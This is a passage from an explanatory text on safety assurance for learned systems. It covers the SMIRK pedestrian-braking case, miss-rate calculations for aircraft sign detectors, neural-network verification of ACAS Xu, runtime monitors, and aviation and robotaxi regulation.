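About 92% of these extra misses were in images of men, and the only man in the verification set was the construction worker. His clothes were probably too different from those in the training images. If he appeared within 50 metres about as often as the child did, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of those images, which is above the 7% limit. This can't be seen from the overall figure of 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and SMIRK met them.

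Another problem, in the last row of the table, is that the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the verification used a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate of 2.3% therefore passed this check without meeting the written requirement.

In the last stage, deployment, Borg and colleagues tested the whole system by driving the simulated car towards pedestrians and shapes. The chosen speeds, distances, angles and types of pedestrian gave 2,430 possible combinations, from which they selected 25 that together include every pair of values at least once. This is an efficient way to find faults that depend on two factors, but it can miss one that appears only when, say, a child is running, close to the car and coming from the right.

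SMIRK braked in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at about 58 km/h, almost exactly its initial speed. Braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have reduced the impact speed to about 12 km/h, so the short distance alone does not explain the impact speed. Both tests still counted as passes because SMIRK was only required to start braking.

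SMIRK also brakes very early. At 70 km/h, a car that can slow at 8 m/s² can wait until 1.2 seconds before impact to brake, but SMIRK brakes fully at 4 seconds. In one test, a car that started at 68 km/h never came within 28 metres of the pedestrian. On a real road, many pedestrians who are 4 seconds from a collision will stop at the kerb, so the car would brake unnecessarily. The simulation can't show this because its pedestrians never change speed. The tests for unnecessary braking used only the simple shapes.

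Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how well its safety case would transfer to one. The simulator contains only what somebody puts in it, so the detector had very few chances to mistake a bush or a road sign for a person. In the simulation, all pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all shapes have the signature of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues also did not consider how SMIRK would interact with the car's other assistance systems.

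Even so, publishing the case was very useful, because anyone can read the results and find the problems with the construction worker and the 3% limit. This is rarely possible with a commercial system.

### From missed images to missed signs

SMIRK's limit of 7% missed images came from earlier research, not from a calculation of how many collisions would be acceptable. Aviation engineers normally start from the acceptable risk and work backwards. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and Pai later revised their analysis.

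The system watches for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. It warns the crew if they are about to enter a restricted area, and it can also brake. Pai analyses only the warning. Because the pilots also watch for signs, a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the system's parts, Dmitriev and colleagues allow the learned component to miss one sign in 5,000.

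The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s and has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking starts, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. This leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. The system uses 12 images, which would fit into that time at ten images a second.

In Pai's version, the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so it misses the sign only if at least seven fail. If each image has an independent probability *p* of failing, the probability of missing the sign is

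P(miss) = sum over *k* = 7 to 12 of C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*),

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* images fail. With *p* = 0.1, this gives about one missed sign in 20,000, four times better than the target. The target is just met at *p* = 0.124. Pai therefore sets a limit of 10% missed images, which leaves some margin.

Using a rougher formula, Dmitriev and colleagues had required only five detections and allowed the network to miss 19% of images. By Pai's formula, a system with those limits would miss about one sign in 2,500, twice as many as the target allows.

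The calculation makes a mediocre detector look very reliable only because it assumes the images are independent, and successive frames rarely are. If the network always got either all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, a 10% failure rate per image would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the target.

SMIRK's results show that real errors can be far from independent. With the check for unfamiliar images, it missed the pedestrian in about 2% of images where one was within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but 2.3% did.

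Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but argues that engineers can still use the formula to set requirements, though not to verify that the finished system meets them. The 10% limit is therefore a reasonable design target, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety. To show that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, engineers have to test it on whole approaches to thousands of different signs.

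Pai also corrects the earlier study, which classified a missing warning as a loss of the warning system. The warning can also be missing when every part of the system is available and working, and an analysis that considers only broken parts would leave out this failure.

The required evidence depends partly on what the pilot can do. Slides from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics describe a related sign detector in three roles. If it only announces signs, it needs level D assurance, the lowest level for software that affects safety. If it can also make emergency stops that the pilot can override, it needs level C. If it supports an aircraft that taxis without a pilot, it needs level A or B, the two strictest. This is sensible as long as the pilot can override the system in time.

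### How much driving is enough?

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its cars average less than one false activation (braking when there is no hazard) per 100,000 km. If false activations were independent and occurred at exactly that rate, the probability of driving *d* kilometres without one would be e^(−*d*/100,000). At 300,000 km this is e^(−3), or about 5%. If the cars cover this distance without a false activation, the carmaker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than one per 100,000 km.

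The same reasoning works for any test that either succeeds or fails. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. For the aircraft system, showing a miss rate below one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 signs without a miss. The 12 images of each sign count together as one trial.

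A good system can easily fail this test. A car that brakes without cause once every 300,000 km is three times better than the target, but it has only a 37% chance of covering 300,000 km without a false activation. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to brake without cause only about once every 5.8 million km. If one false activation occurs, the carmaker needs about 474,000 km in total to support the same claim, and it should decide in advance how to handle that case.

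The result applies only to driving like that in the test. Repeating the same 30 km commute 10,000 times gives 300,000 km of driving, but little evidence of how the system would respond to a bridge on another road that looks like a lorry to the radar. Engineers also have to count every false activation, so they need a definition they can apply consistently.

For rarer harms, the distances are impractical. The average American death rate is about a dozen per billion miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles (400 million km) without a death to show that it is at least as safe as average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take about nine years to cover that distance.

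One alternative is to estimate separately how often false activations happen and how often they lead to serious injury. If false activations happen less than once per 100,000 km, and fewer than one in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, then they cause serious injuries less than once per 100 million km. The carmaker can estimate the second figure from crash data and braking experiments. But if false activations happen mostly in dense traffic, where they are more likely to cause a crash, an average taken from all roads would be too low.

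Simulation can also produce rare situations much more often than they occur in reality. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses images from a flight simulator to test a neural network that detects runways. It varies the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, including angles that would be dangerous to fly, to find where the network fails. Engineers can then weight each failure by how often aircraft would meet those conditions. For example, if the network misses the runway on half of very steep approaches, but only one approach in 10,000 is that steep, these failures add one in 20,000 to the total probability of failure.

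The accuracy of that estimate depends on how realistic the simulated images are and on the assumed frequency of steep approaches. A simulator is also unlikely to reveal a hazard that its designers never thought of. Engineers therefore need to compare its results with track tests and real driving, and may also use mathematical proof or add a runtime monitor.

### When the software changes

A software update can weaken all this evidence. If a carmaker retrains its detector after 300,000 km without a false activation, that record applies to the old version. The new one may be better on average and still brake for a shadow that the old one ignored. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to one part of ordinary software cannot affect another. This is much harder to show for a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any image.

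Moving a model to different hardware can change its behaviour. Paterson and colleagues describe a traffic sign detector that has to run on a small computer in the car. To make it fit, engineers store its internal numbers less precisely. This may reduce its accuracy, so they have to repeat the verification tests on the new hardware.

A carmaker doesn't always have to restart testing from scratch when it changes the software. It can replay recorded drives through the new version and count how often it would have braked, or run it on customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes, as Li Auto did. A thousand cars each driving 1,000 km would cover a million kilometres in a month. If there were no false activations, that would support a claim of at most about one per 330,000 km, but it would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

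A model can also become less reliable as the world changes. A detector trained before electric scooters became common may do worse once they are everywhere. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says engineers have to maintain a safety case throughout the system's life. Paterson and colleagues recommend monitoring both the model's performance and whether the original requirements still make sense. When AMLAS was applied to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, deployment revealed a hazard the designers had missed. The model could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue.

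### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and will apply from 20 January 2027, has a special category for some machines that use machine learning. The regulation covers equipment such as industrial robots, presses and warehouse trucks, but not cars, which have their own approval rules.

Manufacturers can assess most types of machinery themselves. But an independent, government-approved organisation, known as a notified body, has to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This could apply to a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes close. If the manufacturer builds the system into its own machine instead of selling it separately, the notified body has to assess only that system, not the whole machine.

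The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. The regulation justifies outside assessment partly on the grounds that such systems depend on data and are hard to understand, which is also true of frozen models. If the term excluded them, manufacturers could assess most of today's learned detectors themselves.

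The regulation also requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Anyone who later changes a machine, including its software, in a way the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need significant new protection.

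### Looking for reasons to say no

People who write a safety case usually want the product to go on sale, and may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it is not. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that the format itself encourages confirmation bias.

A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the type's safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the work largely as paperwork.

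Some of SMIRK's problems may have a similar cause. The change from 1% to 3% could be a drafting error, but someone trying to prove SMIRK unsafe would probably have noticed it. They would also have objected to passing a test in which the car hit a pedestrian at 58 km/h.

Leveson recommends looking for ways the system could be dangerous instead of trying to show that it is safe. Haddon-Cave suggested calling the safety case a "risk case" to keep attention on what could go wrong. An independent assessor can also help, if they have enough time and expertise and do not depend on the manufacturer for future work.

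Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for objections part of the case. Engineers record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or argument might be wrong, and then have to answer them or openly accept the remaining risk. In the small case above, one defeater would be that the child dummy is easier for radar to detect than a real child. Engineers could answer it by measuring the radar reflections of both. A defeater that nobody thinks of will go unanswered, so the method works best when some of the people involved want to find fault.

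*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to driverless cars. It criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and relying mostly on manual work, which makes it hard to keep a safety case up to date when the software changes often. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) tries to address part of this problem for a car that parks itself. Its method calculates how much confidence to place in the safety case and links this to the operating conditions and to evidence about the model. In principle, the car could then be more cautious in conditions where the evidence is weak.

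In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues use explicit premises to build the argument for a learned runway alignment system for aircraft. This should make it easier for an assessor to identify which premise is wrong, but it does not ensure that anyone will check.

Newer driving systems may need a different kind of safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments for models that combine images, language and driving actions. SMIRK has a separate pedestrian detector, so its engineers could require it to find 93% of pedestrians and measure whether it did. A model that turns camera images directly into driving commands may not output whether it has detected a pedestrian, so engineers would have to judge it mainly by how it drives.

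## Can a neural network that avoids collisions be proved safe?

Tests can show that a model rarely fails, but they can't cover every situation. If engineers can write down exactly what the model must do, a mathematical proof can show that it always does so within stated limits. Researchers have attempted such proofs many times on a set of small neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

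Whether a network can be proved safe depends heavily on which situations the proof covers. Researchers have proved that such networks avoid collisions when both aircraft fly at certain fixed speeds, but over a wider range of speeds the same kind of network can steer an aircraft into a collision.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the successor to TCAS. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu can also command turns. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing one of TCAS's hand-written rules can affect safety in ways that are hard to predict. For ACAS X, engineers describe the problem mathematically, and a computer calculates the best advice for each situation.

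The description is called a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, each defined by details such as the difference in altitude between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing, the previous advice and the time left before they pass. It also lists the available actions, such as advising a climb or giving no advice. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every state that could come next, and it assigns penalties to bad outcomes.

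*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) uses a penalty of 1 for a near-collision, 0.01 for issuing an alert and 0.01 for reversing one. A near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Which advice counts as best depends on these penalties. With a higher penalty for alerts, the system issues fewer of them and the risk of a near-collision rises.

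The computer finds the cheapest action by dynamic programming, which means starting at the moment the aircraft pass and working backwards. With *k* steps left, the expected cost of an action is

cost of action = immediate cost + sum over next states of (probability of that state × lowest cost from there with *k* − 1 steps left).

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude will pass in 20 seconds. The system chooses whether to wait or command a climb, first now and again with 10 seconds left. In each 10-second period without a climb, the other aircraft has a 50% chance of moving to a safe altitude and staying there. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each climb command.

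If the pilot always climbs at once, commanding a climb with 10 seconds left carries a penalty of 0.01, while waiting carries an expected penalty of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The system should therefore command a climb if the danger remains at that point. With 20 seconds left, the system should wait, because there is an even chance that the command will never be needed. Waiting then carries an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, compared with 0.01 for commanding a climb immediately.

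Real pilots take time to respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer gave the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding in each second, which produces an average delay of five seconds. In that model, 16% of pilots have not responded after 10 seconds. The table compares the two cases, excluding the time the climb takes.

| Pilot | Seconds left | Cost of waiting | Cost of commanding a climb | Better choice |
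|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always responds at once | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Climb |
| Always responds at once | 20 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Wait |
| May respond late | 10 | 0.5 | 0.09 | Climb |
| May respond late | 20 | 0.045 | 0.017 | Climb |

Because the response may come late, it is worth commanding the climb 10 seconds earlier. This timing follows from the probabilities, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

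The table of advice also depends on how the model assumes pilots respond when the advice changes. In one version that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested, a pilot who is told to climb instead of descend either follows the new advice or stops responding. In a more detailed version, the pilot may also continue with the old manoeuvre. The table from the more detailed version reverses its advice in more situations, to give the pilot more time to change direction.

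In flight, ACAS X looks up the costs of each action in the finished table. Because sensors are imperfect, it averages those costs over the possible positions of the other aircraft, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. The expected costs can be close. In one of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulated encounters, they were 0.044 for a descent, 0.046 for no advice and 0.055 for a climb.

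The action with the lowest penalty can also look strange. Katz and colleagues describe a case where the system gives no advice when a collision is seconds away, because neither climbing nor descending could prevent it and an alert would only add to the penalty.

### Replacing the table with neural networks

Such tables can be very large. The raw output for ACAS X takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even after engineers reduced the turning table for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 GB. A recent flight computer from GE Aerospace has only 512 MB of memory.

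Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table. Each covers one of five previous commands combined with one of nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five commands, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn.

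Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,300 adjustable numbers. The 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB if each number uses four bytes, or about 5 MB if each uses eight.

These networks are research prototypes based on an early version of ACAS Xu. The ACAS X systems that regulators have accepted use numeric tables, which engineers calculate by dynamic programming from a model they wrote. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, learns from labelled examples. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is therefore only loosely right to describe ACAS X as developed through machine learning.

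### Proving something about a single command

The first proofs covered only a network's output at a single moment. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can check whether a property holds for every input within a given range, such as whether the network always commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Reluplex relies on the simple structure of these networks. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. For any given set of neurons that output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check exactly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible combinations of zero and positive outputs, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by putting off the choice between zero and positive for each neuron as long as possible and ruling out combinations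 that cannot occur.

The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Programs have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes these networks as a benchmark, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

If a property fails for some inputs, it helps to know how often. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property.

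A network can always satisfy a property and still let the aircraft collide. It could correctly command a turn and then cancel it a second later, or command the turn too late for a slow aircraft to get out of the way. To rule this out, researchers have to analyse the whole encounter, including how the aircraft moves after each command.

### An early version that could collide

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove safety across the full range of speeds the networks were trained on. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every command immediately, and a second aircraft that flies straight at a constant speed.

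The researchers worked backwards from every way in which the two aircraft could collide, meaning be within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They calculated where both aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the network on those positions to check whether it would have given the command that led to the collision. If it would have, they went back another second. Whenever the chain reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range, they had found a collision that the network fails to prevent.

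Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so Bak and Tran rounded them before passing them to the network. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to the nearest 500 feet, speeds to the nearest 100 feet per second and headings to the nearest 1.5 degrees. This left a finite number of inputs, so the computer could run the network on each one.

Bak and Tran's method usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed the collisions without rounding, the original networks still failed. In one case, a fast aircraft approached a slow one. The system commanded the slow aircraft to turn as soon as the fast one came within range, but the slow aircraft could not get clear in time. A longer range might prevent this.

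Another case is more worrying because the system caused the collision. The aircraft was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the network turned it back. LeClair and colleagues use the risk ratio as their measure, but a low ratio would not rule out such cases.

A third collision may have resulted from how the networks represent angles. Directions run from −180 to 180 degrees, so when an aircraft directly behind moves slightly sideways, its angle can jump from one end of the scale to the other. A few seconds before the collision, this jump coincided with a change from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead, which would remove the jump.

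Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with both aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch contained about 17 collisions. In all the collisions they found by simulation, the other aircraft was flying at more than 900 feet per second. Working backwards, they found a collision at 390 feet per second. Simulation is still better for estimating how often collisions happen, if the simulated encounters resemble real traffic.

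### Why other studies found a network safe

When Bak and Tran limited the system's own aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h), they could prove that it avoided every collision under their assumptions. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But the ACAS X standards only cover speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,110 km/h), so the proof covers almost none of the speeds the system is meant for.

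In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer proved safety for a similar but simpler system, Horizontal CAS. It has fewer networks, each with half as many neurons per layer, and a range of 50,000 feet. It takes positions as plain coordinates instead of angles. Most importantly, they fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the aircraft using the system and 185 for the other, so a slow aircraft never had to escape from a fast one.

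Bak and Tran tested the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds to see how much the speeds mattered. In about a minute, they proved that the rounded system was safe in all 38,400 groups of possible collisions. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because a network can be safe at one pair of speeds and unsafe at another. A proof of safety therefore means little unless it states the range of speeds it covers.

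Julian and Kochenderfer's assumptions were more demanding in other ways, because their method can allow for uncertain sensors, imprecise turns and a delayed pilot, all of which Bak and Tran left out. A study can thus cover more speeds but be less realistic about other conditions.

Bak and Tran's proofs also apply only to the version that rounds its inputs, but engineers could build the same rounding into the aircraft. More seriously, their method checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran say engineers could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the zone.

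They did not test the original table either, so it is unclear whether the collisions come from errors the networks introduced or from advice already in the table.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Another approach is to expect errors from the network and correct them. To build a "safety net", engineers run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it.

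Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two open-source prototypes, Horizontal CAS and its vertical counterpart.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of exceptions list | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

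Both fit into the memory of current flight computers and run in well under a millisecond on a desktop computer. The training data also served as the test data. This is reasonable here because the network only has to memorise a table that is already complete, but it would be a serious mistake for a pedestrian detector.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and the software rounds every real situation to the nearest point. The horizontal table has 41 values for direction, or one about every 9 degrees. At a distance of 56,000 feet, points in neighbouring directions are nearly 9,000 feet apart. An earlier safety net by Mathieu Damour and colleagues checked whole regions between such points, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft at the same altitude.

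The other limit is that a correct copy of the table is only as safe as the table, because the safety net will reproduce any advice in it that would steer an aircraft into a collision.

Christensen and colleagues also say their file sizes don't indicate how large a complete system would be. Covering the full range of the ACAS Xu standard at similar detail would take about 1.2 billion entries per network, compared with 53,792 in the prototype.

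### Why a pedestrian detector is harder

These methods don't carry over directly to networks that process camera images. An ACAS Xu network receives five physical quantities, and engineers can state which combinations are dangerous. A camera network receives thousands or millions of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that separates all images with a pedestrian from all images without one, so engineers can't give a computer a complete statement to prove.

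Checking every possible combination of inputs is also impossible. Five inputs that can each take ten values have 100,000 combinations. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10^24,082 possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels.

Researchers can often prove that a network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. They start with one image whose correct label is known, define a set of permitted changes and check every image those changes can produce. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* uses a second network to generate realistic variations of a handwritten digit. A proof covers all the variations this second network can produce within set limits, but it can't show that those variations include everything that happens in reality.

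SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, rejected many images of a man in construction clothes because they differed too much from its training data. Proofs about small changes to the training images would not have covered those images.

Engineers can still prove properties of the software that receives the detector's output. For example, they can prove that a car always brakes in time if the detector reports every pedestrian's distance correctly. Such a proof helps find mistakes in the braking logic, but it doesn't cover cases where the detector misses a pedestrian.

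### Adding a simple backup

A different strategy is to let a learned model drive while a runtime monitor supervises it. The monitor is a separate, usually simpler component that can block or replace the model's commands. If it detects that the model is about to do something dangerous, it hands control to a backup that engineers can verify.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup could simply brake as hard as possible. Suppose the monitor checks the situation every *T* seconds. Before it accepts another command from the model, it has to make sure that the car could still stop afterwards, even if the model accelerates as hard as it can. The monitor therefore switches to the backup when

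distance < *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*) + margin,

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its strongest acceleration and *b* its strongest braking. The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the third is the distance needed to stop after that.

At 50 km/h, with checks every 0.1 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², braking of 8 m/s² and no margin, the monitor switches to the backup 14 metres from the obstacle, while there is still room to stop. At any greater distance, the car can safely carry out one more command, whatever it is. Engineers can repeat this argument for each check to prove that the car never hits the obstacle, and they don't need to know how the model works.

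The proof depends on the numbers in the formula. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it could still hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. Engineers could always assume 5 m/s², but the monitor would then switch at 21.5 metres, 7.5 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road.

This makes false activations more likely. A monitor that checks only whether the car can brake in time will also intervene when the model is about to steer safely around a parked van. If the monitor adds a 2-metre margin for sensor errors, but the model normally stops 1.5 metres behind the car in front, the backup will brake hard at the end of every queue. After taking over, the monitor should wait until there is room to spare before returning control, or the two controllers may keep alternating.

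A smoother method is to limit the model's commands gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers the use of one such method, control barrier functions, on an F-16. For the car, engineers could define a quantity *h* as the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop, and require that *h* never shrink faster than half its current value per second. At 50 km/h, the car could not accelerate once *h* fell to 28 metres, and would have to brake at 4 m/s² at 14 metres and at the full 8 m/s² at zero. This avoids a sudden switch but intervenes much earlier.

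The hardest assumption to justify is that the monitor senses its surroundings correctly. A safety margin can allow for a distance measurement that is off by a metre, but not for a pedestrian who is missing from the data. If the monitor uses the same camera and detector as the model, both will miss the same pedestrian. Separate sensors help, but a radar-based monitor that treats every echo as an obstacle will brake for a harmless steel plate in the road. To recognise that the plate is harmless, the monitor would need something like a learned classifier, which would make it much harder to verify.

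A child hidden behind parked cars may first become visible 12 metres ahead, when the car has already passed the 14-metre limit. To keep its guarantee, the monitor would have to slow the car whenever somebody could be hidden nearby.

The FAA lists several questions that developers of such monitors should answer. One is why the backup isn't always in charge if it is guaranteed to be safe. For the car, the answer is easy, because a controller that can only brake can't drive anywhere. It is harder to show that the monitor switches at the right moment and that the backup works from every situation in which it may take over. Because an aircraft can't just stop, Auto GCAS, which supervises a pilot instead of a network, has to fly a complete recovery.

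### Where the aviation rules stand

Aviation authorities have not settled what evidence to require for a learned system. Engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a requirement, but the FAA acknowledged in its 2024 roadmap that nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. It concluded that existing guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate for learned systems.

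The FAA plans to start with less critical uses and agree with each project's developer on the evidence for that project. It gives lower priority to models that keep learning in service than to models that stay fixed after training. In 2024, it estimated that methods for highly critical fixed models might be ready in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It set no date for general guidance.

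*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), research done for the FAA, reviews verification methods and runtime monitors and recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with formal rules. In November 2025, it proposed general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

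In June, EASA (2026) also released draft technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that people supervise remotely or not at all. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person's role has to be realistic in both normal and abnormal situations.

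Some of EASA's requirements are difficult to meet for large networks. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data, but acknowledges that the available statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful. A safety net avoids this problem by checking every point in the table, which is possible only because the table is finite.

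Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard from SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment. Their joint committee has worked on AI since 2019, and its main document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers how to develop and check aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026.

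The committee missed that date. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

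## What replaces human override when nobody on board can drive?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over when its software reaches its limits, and future models may have no pedals or steering wheel. The software has to determine when and where to stop, and when it is safe to move again.

People can still override the car, but most of them are outside it. Remote staff can approve some decisions, a firefighter may need to keep the car still, and the company or a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road.

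### Choosing where to stop

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway meets the definition, even if a lorry later hits it. UN documents now use the more accurate term "mitigated risk condition".

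The UN's new rules on automated driving specify when a car must reach this condition but not where it should stop. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists several acceptable outcomes: stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, or driving to the nearest parking spot.

The best choice depends largely on how well the car can still drive. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used a five-step scale, which appears in a crash investigation it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

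| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of the day |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that could affect driving | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections |
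| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car on a motorway loses one of its sensors 2 km before an exit. If the fault gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing per kilometre, the risk of driving to the exit is 1 in 50,000. If it stops in its lane and waits for a recovery truck, the chance that another vehicle hits it might be 1 in 500, so driving on is 100 times safer. If the fault instead gave it a 1 in 100 chance of crashing per kilometre, stopping would be ten times safer.

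The danger of stopping in a fast lane is real, as the fatal BlueCruise crashes into stationary vehicles show.

A scale like Cruise's works only for faults that the car can detect. It doesn't help when every component is working but the software has misunderstood what is around the car.

### What remote staff can do

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who can see the car's surroundings through its cameras. At Waymo, the largest American operator, they answer questions from the software, such as whether a road is closed, and can suggest a route. The onboard software still drives the car and can reject the suggestion. European rules similarly allow a "remote intervention operator" to help a fully automated vehicle but not to drive it, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry.

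This is a form of approval, which is too slow for emergency braking. But a car stopped at a closed road can usually wait for an answer.

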